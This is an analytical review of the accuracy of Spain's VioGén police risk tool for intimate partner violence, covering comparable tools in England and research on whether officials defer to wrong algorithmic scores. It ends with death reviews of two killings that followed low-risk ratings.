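*Protocol for the police gender violence risk assessment (VPR4.0)* (2019), a much larger study, tested version 4.0 on 7,147 new complaints followed for 320 days. In that time 14.3 per cent of the women reported new violence, more than half of them within three months. *Intimate Partner Homicide Risk Assessment by Police in Spain* (López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues, 2021) also gives the ministry's figures for version 5.0. The six-month predictive values below follow from the 2016 study's other results.

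| Form and follow-up | Reported new violence | Sensitivity | Specificity | New violence among flagged | No new violence among unflagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPR 3.1, 3 months | 4.9% | 85% | 54% | 8.7% | 98.6% | 0.71 |
| VPR 3.1, 6 months | 12.0% | 61% | 54% | 15% | 91% | 0.58 |
| VPR 4.0, 320 days | 14.3% | 79% | 35% | 17% | 91% | 0.62 |
| VPR 5.0, 1 year | about 15% | 82% | 34% | 17% | 92% | 0.64 |

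The formula in version 4.0 adds some information, but not very much. Its sensitivity was 79 per cent largely because it flagged most women. Of every 1,000 women, it flagged about 670, including 113 of the 143 who reported new violence. A random selection of 670 women would have included about 96 of those 143. The "no risk" result was right 91 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for predicting no new violence for every woman.

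It is not certain which women count as "flagged" in these later figures, but the numbers make more sense if the line again ran between "not appreciated" and "low". *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a human rights assessment by a team mainly from the University of Valencia, describes the 2019 study as comparing medium risk and above with everything lower. That would put two thirds of the women at medium or above, whereas the assessment's own table of official data puts only about 8 per cent of active cases there at the end of 2016.

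This affects one of the Valencia team's main conclusions, that fewer than 20 per cent of women graded medium or above are attacked again. If the line was lower, the 17 per cent mostly describes women graded low, and the rate at medium and above was higher. The ministry's figures for version 5.0 also suggest a higher rate. López-Ossorio and colleagues report, in an unclearly worded sentence, a margin of error of 8.3 to 13.7 per cent for the lowest levels. A predictive value of 92 per cent implies an error of about 8 per cent, so this most likely means that 8.3 per cent of women at "not appreciated" and 13.7 per cent at "low" reported new violence within a year. At the two highest levels, the form apparently classified 54 per cent correctly.

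All these results come from forms that Spain's Interior Ministry replaced in 2025. The old sensitivity figures are of little use for judging the boundary between low and medium risk, which now matters most. In the Madrid sample, 20 women reported new violence within three months, of whom 15 had been graded "not appreciated" or low and five medium. At the low-medium boundary, the 2013 form's sensitivity was therefore 25 per cent, not 85.

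Overrides also look more useful at this boundary. In the same sample, 4 per cent of the women below medium reported new violence, against 13 per cent of those at medium or above. A sign about three and a half times as common among women who reported new violence as among those who did not would raise a woman's risk from the lower figure to roughly the higher one. These are small numbers from an old form, but they suggest that an officer choosing between low and medium needs less extra evidence than the first worked example implies.

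### What protection and silence do to the figures

Follow-up studies count what happened after the police had acted, so if patrols kept a violent husband away, they count his wife's case as a false alarm. The 2019 study tried to measure this effect with 194 women who received no protection because the police had made their cases inactive, although their forms had shown some risk. According to Martínez Garay, 38.7 per cent of them suffered repeat violence, compared with 13.6 per cent of women who had protection. The Valencia team urges caution about the size of the group but concludes that protection works.

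The comparison is weaker than that, at least as the team describes it, because all 194 cases had come back into the system through a new complaint. The group could not include a woman whose husband left her alone after her case went inactive, so 38.7 per cent is probably too high an estimate of the danger.

Even if these figures are correct, most warnings were false. Of 100 protected women, about 14 reported new violence, and about 39 would have done so without protection. Protection would then have prevented violence in 25 cases that the statistics count as false alarms. The other 61 women would not have reported an attack either way.

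Police action distorts the results least for women with the lowest scores, who got mainly advice and telephone contact. Their recorded rates of new violence are probably closer to what would have happened without police action. The studies are therefore more informative about whether officers should accept a low score than about whether they should accept a high one.

Unreported violence is a bigger problem for low scores than for high ones. If a woman with a low score is hit again and does not go back to the police, researchers count her score as correct. They cannot detect the error from the police records, and neither can anyone who later uses those records to improve the formula.

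Outsiders also cannot easily check the results. Members of the police and the ministry took part in the main VioGén studies, and a police foundation paid for the one in Madrid. The studies appeared in peer-reviewed journals and openly reported some unflattering results, such as the drop to near chance at six months. But when the Martínez Garay team asked the ministry for data to test the tool's accuracy, it received one sample with no information on repeat violence and another with only a rough substitute for that information. The ministry told the team that the substitute gave about twice the true count of violent repeats.

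### Predicting killings

The main VPR scale barely predicts which women a partner will kill. When López-Ossorio and colleagues tested version 5.0 on killings, its AUC was 0.54, which they could not distinguish from chance. The ministry added the H-scale for this reason.

The H-scale was built by comparing 159 killings between 2006 and 2018 with 2,000 randomly chosen complaints from late 2016 that had not ended in death. Of the form's 35 indicators, 13 were significantly more common in the killings. Each of the 13 has a weight equal to its odds ratio, which measures how strongly it was associated with the killings. Threats of suicide by the man have a weight of 8.1, his money or work problems 6.3, the woman's own addiction 5.1 and his exaggerated jealousy 1.5. The score is the sum of the weights of the indicators present. A score of up to 3.232 is low, up to 12.883 is medium, and above that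 is high.

A man who is jealous and controlling scores 3.232, exactly the top of the low band. If he also threatens suicide, he moves into the medium band, and if he then loses his job, he moves into the high band. These results are based on the original version, and the 2025 version may differ.

In the part of the sample held back for testing, the scale rated 84 per cent of the women who had been killed as medium or high risk, with a specificity of 60 per cent and an AUC of 0.80. Nineteen per cent of the women it flagged had been killed, as had 3 per cent of those it did not flag. These two percentages would not hold for police caseloads, where killings are much rarer than the one in ten in the test sample. If 20 of every 100,000 women on police files were killed, the scale would flag about 40,000 women, including 17 of the 20 who were killed.

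In August 2026 about one active case in eight carried the mark of "special relevance", so the police receive warnings on far fewer than 40 per cent of cases. If the mark corresponds to the H-scale's high band, which held about an eighth of the test sample, then the share of killings that fell in that band, 48 per cent, is a better guide to the mark's sensitivity than the 84 per cent figure.

The results also call for caution because the two groups of cases were collected differently. Only 28 per cent of the women killed had ever reported the man. For the rest, trained staff filled in the VPR after the death, using material from the teams that review such killings. The women in the comparison group had all gone to the police and answered an officer's questions. This difference probably explains the study's strangest result, that women who believed their partner capable of killing them were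 much *less* common among those killed. The police had never asked most of the women who were killed. The result is therefore not a reason for officers to find a woman's fear reassuring.

The H-scale predicts killings better than the main scale does, but the conditions of its test only loosely resemble those in a police station. An officer who raises the risk level because something about a case seems deadly is overriding a formula that predicted killings very poorly until 2019. These figures do not measure how accurate the formula is on new cases.

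### How well officers predict on their own

None of these Spanish studies tested officers' judgement without the score. The nearest comparison in Spain is with forensic doctors, whom judges can ask to reassess a woman's risk. The doctor fills in the same VPR form as part of a wider examination. Martínez Garay obtained data on 117 such assessments from March 2021 to March 2022. The doctor's form gave the same risk level as the police form in 45 per cent of them, a higher level in 34 per cent and a lower one in 21 per cent.

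Judges ask for these assessments mostly in difficult or serious cases, so the rate of disagreement is not typical. The data also don't show whose grade was right. But the police and the doctors used the same formula, so their grades differed because their answers on the form did. The heads of two forensic units told the Valencia team that doctors can judge mental disorders better than the police can. They also said that doctors interview the man, who seldom makes a statement to the police, and that the woman is often calmer by then and remembers more. These reasons support revising the answers on the form when more information is available.

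England and Wales offer a better test of police judgement, because officers there set the grade themselves after going through the DASH checklist. *An Assessment of Risk Assessment in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, 2024) summarises three papers Grogger co-wrote on Greater Manchester Police, the third-largest force in the two countries. The papers used about 154,000 incidents from 2014 to 2019 between men and women in a relationship. They measured whether there was another call within 12 months about domestic abuse involving serious violence or a sexual offence.

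Officers' grades barely predicted which cases would lead to a serious repeat, with an AUC of 0.515. Officers had graded only 11 per cent of the cases that led to a serious repeat as high risk. Together these figures imply that they gave the same grade to 8 per cent of the cases that did not.

The researchers then trained a random forest, a statistical model that combines the results of many decision trees. Using only the DASH answers, it reached an AUC of up to 0.60 and missed as few as 28 per cent of serious repeats. Using only police records of the incident and both people's histories, it reached 0.64 and missed as few as 24 per cent. Adding the DASH answers to the records made little difference.

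The fall from 89 to 24 per cent exaggerates the model's advantage. The researchers weighted a missed case as 5, 10 or 15 times as bad as a false alarm, so the model flagged many more women than officers did. If one model achieved both of the best figures, it flagged roughly half of the women who had no serious repeat. A police force could not give that many women the protection it now reserves for fewer than one in ten. A fairer comparison would have officers and the model flag the same number of cases. The AUC depends less on this weighting, and by that measure the model was better than the officers, though still far from good.

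Protection could also have made the officers look worse than they were, by preventing attacks they had predicted. The researchers estimated what would have happened without it and repeated the test for officers with at least 100 cases. The officers' measured skill rose somewhat but remained low. In any case, the protection that followed a high-risk grade had no detectable effect on serious repeat violence. Criminal charges reduced it by about five percentage points, or 40 per cent of the usual rate. That estimate assumes that the records capture whatever led police to charge some men and not others, which Grogger acknowledges is a strong assumption.

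### Why officers' grades went wrong

Grogger attributes the errors mainly to two habits. The first was reacting too strongly to striking facts. A threat to kill raised the chance of a high-risk grade by 11.5 percentage points more than it raised the chance of a serious repeat, and injuries and threats to children had similar effects. The second was giving weight to rare signs that fit the picture of a dangerous man, such as strangulation, while overlooking common ones. Alcohol or drug problems, present in nearly 40 per cent of incidents, predicted serious repeats but did not affect officers' grades.

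Some of this apparent overreaction may be sensible. Officers use DASH to assess the risk of serious harm, and a killing matters far more than another assault. López-Ossorio and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Spencer and Stith, which found that earlier strangulation, threats with a weapon and threats of harm were among the strongest predictors of killings by a partner. An officer who grades a strangulation case as high risk may be trying to prevent a death, but the Manchester outcome measure gives a death no more weight than any other serious repeat. This still doesn't justify ignoring alcohol.

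Officers also had little chance to learn how to assess risk. Grogger cites earlier research in three English police forces, where few officers could recall being trained to do so and officers received little feedback.

*The 'officer effect' in risk assessment for domestic abuse* (Myhill, Hohl and Johnson, 2023) found that women's answers to the DASH checklist depended partly on which officer asked the questions. The effect was strongest for controlling and coercive behaviour and weakest for physical injuries. This makes sense because an officer can see a bruise, but a woman may mention that her husband checks her phone only if the officer asks patiently. Differences between officers therefore also affect any score calculated from answers they collect, as VioGén's is.

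The Manchester results are a good argument for giving officers a formula, but they do not show that officers should never override one, because the Manchester officers had no computed score to start from. Grogger cites recent studies in other fields in which people usually did worse when they overturned an algorithm's recommendation. An officer who raises VioGén's level on a hunch would probably do worse too. The case of the sleeping man in the car is different because the formula has no item for him.

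### DARAT

Two English forces, Hampshire and Thames Valley Police, have tried to build a replacement for the officer's unaided grade. *DARAT*, their entry in the British government's register of algorithmic tools, describes a random forest that uses police records, earlier DASH assessments and the current incident to predict harm over the following year. At the time of the entry, the tool was still in development and officers were not using it for decisions.

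The two forces say DASH is a great way to gather data but was not designed to predict. They add that police forces apply different and arguably arbitrary cut-off scores, and that officers rarely learn how their assessments turned out. In their tests, DASH put 46.83 per cent of cases in the correct one of three categories. An early version of DARAT was correct 20 percentage points more often and was nearly three times as sensitive to the most harmful outcomes.

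The test favoured DARAT, however, because it used categories that the forces had defined for the new tool. A "standard" grade counted as correct only if no domestic offence followed within the year. But an officer who graded a case "standard" on DASH meant that serious harm seemed unlikely, and a minor offence six months later would not contradict that. This mismatch probably explains part of the 20-point gap. DARAT was also right in about 67 per cent of cases, so somebody would still have to correct the other third.

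Hampshire and Thames Valley Police planned to show the supervisor who finalises the grade both the model's result and the kinds of data behind it, and to train officers in what the model leaves out. Supervisors could raise or lower the grade, but would probably need stronger evidence to lower it, a softer version of VioGén's rule that grades can only be raised. The forces themselves list the risk that professionals will follow the model when they should use discretion.

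### Women born outside Spain

The Valencia team found signs that VioGén protects women born abroad less well. According to a 2019 national survey that Martínez Garay cites, 3.9 per cent of foreign-born women had suffered physical or sexual violence from a partner in the past year, compared with 1.5 per cent of women born in Spain. Foreign-born women are also more likely to be in VioGén, but the difference shrinks at higher risk levels. Relative to population, from 2015 to 2021 there were 2.45 times as many foreign-born as Spanish-born women at "not appreciated" risk, 2.01 times as many at low risk and 1.86 times as many at medium risk or above.

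The gap is modest among women already in the system. According to the team's figures, 11.6 per cent of foreign-born women with active cases were rated medium risk or above at the end of 2021, compared with 13.5 per cent of Spanish-born women. Whether even this gap is a fault depends on how much danger the women were in afterwards.

The ministry replied that foreign women make more first complaints but suffer less repeat violence, and that the item on foreign origin has no weight in the formula. It sent the team a sample of 32,466 assessments from 2019 with a year of follow-up. The records showed new violence against 18 per cent of the women born in Spain and 9 per cent of those born abroad. On these figures, foreign-born women should have had lower grades than they did.

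The team doubts that the records capture every repeat attack. A woman without residence papers may fear deportation if she goes back to the police. She may depend on the man for money, have no family nearby, or worry that he will lose his own permit if she complains again. A frontline victim-support worker and two police officers described several of these pressures to the team. If these pressures keep women from reporting a second attack, the 9 per cent figure is too low.

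Killings are harder to leave unreported, and they show the opposite pattern. From 2015 to 2021, partners or former partners killed 43 Spanish-born and 41 foreign-born women who had previously made a complaint. Martínez Garay calculates that, relative to population, the foreign-born rate was more than five times as high. But foreign-born women are also much more likely to have a case in the first place. Set against the number of active cases in the team's tables, their rate was about 2.3 times as high. (This is a rough comparison, since some of the women killed may not have had an active case.)

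So foreign-born women in the system had half the recorded repeat violence and about twice the rate of killings. Underreporting would explain this well. Or they may in fact suffer fewer repeat assaults, but more of the attacks are lethal, since the main scale's failure to predict killings shows that the two can have different causes. Interviewing a sample of women a year after their complaints, whether or not they had returned to the police, would help separate these explanations.

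If these women underreport violence, follow-up studies based on complaints will keep finding that they are at low risk, and a formula fitted to the same complaints will keep rating them low risk. An officer who phones such a woman after 60 days and hears that nothing has happened should consider whether she could safely have disclosed violence.

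## Experiments: do people follow a wrong score?

An officer can have good reason to trust low scores in general and still be wrong to accept one when there are signs of danger in the case. Follow-up studies can't show how often this happens, because they don't measure what the officer would have decided without the score. In an experiment, researchers can deliberately give people wrong advice and compare their decisions with those of people who never saw it. In most of these experiments, people rejected advice that plainly conflicted with other evidence, but they were worse at noticing a problem when nothing else on the screen pointed to it.

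### How to separate bias from justified reliance

Suppose 200 officers read the same file about a man who has been sleeping in his car outside his wife's flat. The researchers know that he later attacked her. Half the officers also see a computed risk score of "low", and the other half see no score. In this invented example, 60 of the 100 officers without the score rate the case medium or above, compared with 45 of the 100 who see it. So 55 officers agree with the wrong score, but about 40 of them would have made the same mistake without it, which leaves about 15 who were misled by the score.

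Those 15 showed automation bias, since the file contained what they needed to get the case right. But researchers also have to test files on which the score is correct. If a correct score raises the share of officers who grade a case correctly from 60 to 80 per cent, and nine scores in ten are correct, then over 1,000 cases officers would get 180 more right because of correct scores and 15 more wrong because of incorrect ones. A police force would want to keep the tool and try to prevent the 15 errors.

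*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, instead measures automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI. This counts agreement as bias even when it was sensible.

It also matters whether officers see the score before or after they grade the risk. The officers in the example saw it before, as VioGén's users do. Researchers can instead ask each officer for a grade, then show the score and allow a revision. This shows which officers changed their minds, but someone who has just written "high" may be reluctant to take it back, so the method probably understates how much a score influences officers who see it first. To test whether grading first makes officers less likely to follow a wrong score, an experiment needs one group that grades first and another that sees the score first.

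Wrong advice can also lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a false warning, or errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. An officer who accepts a low score for a victim who is later attacked makes an error of omission, but most experiments test errors of commission.

### Earlier experiments with Dutch police and civil servants

*‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers in 2021. Each officer read up to three reports, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and chose one of two places from which to block the suspects' escape. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places, sometimes with a reason. The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would tend to favour. For example, cash-machine robbers usually flee by motorway, so officers would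 want to be near the motorway.

On a seven-point scale, officers trusted advice that matched this professional view about 0.4 points more than advice that went against it. They were only slightly more likely to follow advice they trusted more. By the study's estimates, 0.4 points of extra trust would raise a 50 per cent chance of following the advice to about 52 per cent. However, agreement may also influence officers in ways that the trust scale does not measure.

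Selten and colleagues conclude that officers do not trust AI blindly but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. They also write that officers "only trust" such advice, which is too strong, because even advice that contradicted their view scored between 4.7 and 5 out of 7 for trust. Neither place in the experiment was objectively correct, so it can't show whether officers follow a wrong recommendation. It does suggest a risk that an officer using VioGén who already thinks a woman is exaggerating will find a low score especially convincing.

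Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, gave participants a score that conflicted with other evidence. Participants acted as school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a written appraisal of each teacher and a score out of ten for future performance, which the instructions described as 95 per cent accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst appraisal. Some participants were told that an algorithm had produced the score, and others that human consultants had.

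| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 Dutch citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 Dutch citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 Dutch civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Only the civil servants showed a statistically significant difference, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of benefit fraud. Among civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

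These results are evidence against automatic deference, but they don't show that the participants judged well, because nobody knows which teacher was the weakest. If the score was as accurate as participants were told, it probably deserved more weight than most of them gave it.

The same study tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In some versions, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. Citizens followed the score in 12.3 per cent of cases when the teacher had a Moroccan surname and 8.6 per cent when the surname was Dutch, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Civil servants followed it less often for the Moroccan surname (5 per cent) than for the Dutch one (8.3 per cent), which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute to the scandal. They also cite Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky courts, where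 judges more often accepted low risk scores for white defendants and overrode similar scores for Black defendants. Spanish officers could also accept a "low" score more readily for some women than for others, but none of these studies tested that.

### Predicting who will reoffend

Experiments on reoffending come closer to VioGén's task, because participants predict what a person will do. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi, the Catalan prison tool. The participants included online workers, students and practitioners in relevant fields, and professionals who use RisCanvi. They read a prisoner's characteristics and estimated the chance that the prisoner would return to prison within two years. They could revise their estimate after seeing the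 tool's.

Participants moved towards the tool's estimate and became slightly more accurate. The students and professionals also predicted better than the online workers. Relying on the tool was therefore justified on average, but some participants may still have given up a correct answer for the tool's wrong one. In discussions afterwards, the professionals rejected full automation but valued the tool for training and for double-checking difficult cases.

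Members of the public often rely too little on algorithmic advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed only 7 per cent of their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another experiment, by Green and Chen, advice made people more accurate, but they still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

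### Recent experiments with professionals

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether human overseers correct a discriminatory AI. The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in summer 2023. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. Some decided alone, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The instructions warned the group with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

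Participants followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. This weak influence was still enough to reverse which gender they favoured. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men. People can therefore reject an AI's advice often and still pass on its bias, so a high override rate would not prove that oversight works.

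In interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Commission's summary for a general audience, therefore calls for more than human checks.

A University of Washington experiment, described in HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, found that AI advice had a stronger influence. Participants picked three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated suggestions that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little else to base their choices on. The Dutch school-board members, by contrast, saw each score beside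 a written appraisal that contradicted it. People seem to resist bad advice much better when they can see the contrary evidence.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The experiment tested only errors of commission, so the cadets' low rate is little evidence of whether they would notice a danger that the AI had missed.

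Grimon and Mills (2025) ran the most informative recent trial, reported in *Better Together?*, in real child protection work in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. It included 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For randomly selected households, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They didn't have to consult the score, but they recorded it in their notes for at least 73 per cent of the decisions where it was available.

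Children in the households with scores later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about three fewer per 100 children. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068), while a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit narrowly meets it (p = 0.046). The reduction did not come from teams following the score, since they investigated about as many families as they did without it and did not investigate high-scoring children more often.

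Grimon and Mills think the score helped the teams use information that the algorithm lacked. The score summarised the family's history with the agency but left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud. The discussion notes suggest that teams with the score paid more attention to what had changed in the family. Their training had also included cases in which the score alone would mislead, such as a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse.

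Grimon and Mills could not run a group in which the algorithm decided alone, but they estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have. The trial did not examine wrong scores separately, but it does show that officials can benefit from a score without deferring to it, at least when they know something it leaves out. Spanish officers have less of this advantage, because VioGén calculates its score from their own answers about the latest incident.

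### Wrong scores in real cases

Researchers could not ethically plant wrong scores in real child protection cases, but a technical fault produced some in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's hotline use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. After the county introduced the scoring tool in August 2016, database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros for facts about a family, so staff saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

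Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, hotline staff chose to investigate almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated reports with the same score alike. Investigators then opened cases for more than half of the families with understated scores, compared with 15 per cent of the others in that range. The hotline staff had evidently noticed real problems that the score understated.

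Staff were less successful with false warnings. Above a certain risk, the tool labelled an investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. Despite this rule, they investigated only 66 per cent of all reports with the label, but they still investigated 57 per cent of those that had it by mistake.

This is the strongest evidence against the view that people always defer, partly because it covers errors of omission, the kind that matters most in VioGén. But the conditions favoured the staff. They had learned to do the job before the tool existed, and they could still find the facts that the fault left out by looking up the correct records. If a formula has all the facts but weighs them badly, an officer has no missing record to find.

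The staff did not ignore the tool either. They investigated 71 per cent of the reports that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58 per cent of those that would have qualified before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland courts, where human error had produced some incorrect sentencing recommendations. Judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences, but to discount those that were mistakenly harsh. If police officers behave similarly, they will catch fewer of the errors that leave a woman without protection than of those that overstate her risk.

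### Tested remedies

There is little evidence on whether people are less likely to follow a wrong score if they judge the risk themselves before seeing it. Portela and colleagues asked participants for an estimate before showing them the tool's. This measures how much people change their estimates, but not whether judging first protects them. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) found that laypeople predicting re-arrest did not anchor on the tool's prediction, so judging first may have made little difference to them. But they assessed most cases in under ten seconds, and an officer who has spent an hour with a victim may hold a first opinion more firmly.

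**Explanations.** Results with police are discouraging. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, giving officers a reason for the recommendation changed their trust by about 0.13 points out of seven, which could easily be due to chance. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a predictive policing system on retired police officers and laypeople. The combined version raised the retired officers' trust without improving their decisions, which could be harmful if the system is wrong. Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer (2025), in *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet*, argue that appropriate reliance in policing depends on context. The parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, reports that explanations made decisions fairer, which is different from helping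 people catch a wrong score.

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one, despite receiving a warning. Everyone who used the discriminatory AI received the warning, so its separate effect is unknown. The Dutch benefits scandal may have been a much more prominent warning, but it seems to have made civil servants warier of algorithms in general rather than better at spotting a bad score.

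**Accountability.** De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which holding people accountable for their decisions reduced automation bias. In VioGén, accountability could instead encourage deference, because officers have to justify their decision only when they raise the score.

Portela and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid in which online workers predicted reoffending better than COMPAS, an American risk tool. The workers learned the true outcome after every prediction. In a later study without this feedback, people did worse than the algorithm. Officers might therefore get better at recognising wrong scores if they learned what happened to the women they assessed.

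### What carries over to a police station

The Dutch civil servants rejected the algorithm's score about 95 per cent of the time, while Spanish officers reportedly accept VioGén's score about 95 per cent of the time. These figures are compatible because every score in the Dutch experiment conflicted with a written appraisal, and many Spanish cases probably contain no such conflict. A comparable Spanish figure would cover only cases in which the officer had specific evidence that the score was too low. The officer would also have to find that evidence, perhaps by telephoning a sister or a neighbour, whereas the Dutch participants saw it on the screen.

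Police decisions have much higher stakes than a survey about hypothetical teachers. Child protection staff face comparable stakes, and the findings from Colorado and Allegheny suggest that serious consequences do not by themselves make officials defer. But the Colorado workers decided in groups and had to agree unanimously, while a Spanish officer may complete the form alone at night. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research linking time pressure and complex tasks to greater reliance on automated advice.

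Blame is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. A participant who wrongly rejects a score loses at most a small payment, while an officer may face an inquiry after a death. The experiments described here did not vary the threat of blame, so they cannot show whether it makes officers raise scores more or less often.

Repeated use could strengthen or weaken reliance on scores. An officer who sees hundreds of low scores with no reported attack afterwards may stop looking for exceptions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) assumes in its mathematical model that judges respond more to an algorithm's recommendations when they see them in a larger share of cases. Kentucky's experience suggests that reliance can instead weaken. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, pre-trial releases rose after the state made risk scores mandatory in 2011, but the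 effect almost disappeared within a few years. Most experiments are too short to detect either change.

Participants in these experiments could reject advice they distrusted in either direction, whereas officers using VioGén can raise a risk score but not lower it. Two effects of this rule are plausible but untested. If officers were as sceptical as the West Point cadets, their mistaken rejections would lead to unnecessary protection. Officers might also fill in the form more cautiously if they knew they could not lower the result.

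*Police are Influenced by Anchoring and Risk When Allocating Resources* (Kebbell, 2021) reports the experiment closest to this subject, in which 66 police officers rated scenarios of partner violence. Officers who began with a low-risk scenario rated the later ones as more dangerous than officers who began with a high-risk one. Half the officers had a structured professional judgement tool, which made no difference to their ratings. An officer who has just dealt with a near-fatal assault may therefore underrate the next case and have less reason to question a low score. But Kebbell's officers saw no computed score, and no published experiment appears to have given serving officers domestic violence cases with a score that the researchers knew was wrong.

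## Death reviews: what is known when a low score preceded a killing

Killings of women whom VioGén had rated low risk are the closest real-life equivalent of the experiment that nobody has run. In each case, an officer saw a low score, knew some things about the couple, and left the risk level unchanged. Two cases have enough public detail to examine whether the officer had grounds to raise it. The Interior Ministry does not release counts of deaths by risk level, which would show how common such cases are, so most of what is known comes from journalists.

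### Lobna Hemid, Madrid, 2022

On 11 January 2022, in a flat outside Madrid, Bouthaer el Banaisati smashed a wooden shoe rack during an argument over housework and beat his wife, Lobna Hemid, with a piece of it. Neighbours heard her scream, and the couple's four children, aged six to twelve, were at home. Hemid told the police that her husband regularly punched and kicked her and called her worthless. She had never reported him before. According to a police report, she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. The fullest account is a 2024 New York Times investigation, reprinted in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper.

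An officer answered the form's 35 questions, VioGén returned "low", and the police accepted the score. They held el Banaisati overnight, but he was free the next day. A few days later Hemid obtained a restraining order. Her husband moved into a flat less than 500 metres away and, according to family and friends, kept threatening her. Her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help and was told that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Seven weeks after the assault, the day before Hemid was due in court to file for divorce, el Banaisati stabbed her to death and killed himself.

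The officer could have raised the level that night. But much of what Hemid described, such as the beating and the insults, was the kind of thing the form already asks about. The best additional evidence was outside the station. Neighbours told the newspaper that the police had not interviewed them. Nobody had questioned staff at the children's school either, and they said they had seen signs of trouble. Relatives said that el Banaisati had a life-threatening cancer that made him behave erratically. A neighbour's account might have changed some answers on the form. The illness looks more like grounds for an override, if no item on the form covered it.

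The police have not released the completed form, so outsiders can't check the answers. But the low score suggests that the officer did not mark both suicide threats and money or work problems. The H-scale was already in use, and on its published weights those two items together score 14.4, in the high band, so marking both would probably have raised the case above low automatically. Either el Banaisati did not have both warning signs, or the officer did not learn of them. Since he later killed himself, a reviewer would want to know what Hemid said when the officer asked about suicide threats, and whether anyone else was asked.

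The following seven weeks may have offered a better opportunity. The current protocol requires a new VPR after a breach of a court order, and an officer completing one could record that the man had moved in around the corner and was still making threats. The newspaper's account does not make clear whether anyone reported the threats to the police. If the lawyer's answer discouraged the family from reporting them, someone outside the police deferred to the score, and override statistics would not count the case as deference.

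### Itziar Prats, Castellón, 2018

Itziar Prats, a psychologist, went to a police station in Castellón in the early hours of 24 February 2018 with recordings of her husband on her phone. AlgorithmWatch reported that he could be heard saying "We will all end up dead and me in jail" and "I will take away from you what you love most". Prats also said he had broken the buggy of their two-year-old daughter, Martina, and slapped their six-year-old, Nerea. The officer entered her answers in VioGén and issued a report that rated the risk as low.

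In court a few days later, Prats asked the judge to forbid her husband's visits with the girls. The judge refused, partly because the police had estimated the risk as low. On 25 September, during a visit arranged in family court, their father killed both girls as they slept at his home, then jumped out of a window.

The officer in this case had stronger evidence for an override than the officer in Hemid's case. The recordings corroborated the threats and showed their wording, which the formula could not take into account. An officer marks "yes" for threats whether the man shouted something vague or said that the whole family would die. The second recording also suggested a danger to the children, but the form then in use, version 4.0, was designed to predict new violence against the woman. According to Prats's lawyer, the ministry did not adapt the forms to cover children until after this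 case. The revised protocol of March 2019 added the warning for children at risk.

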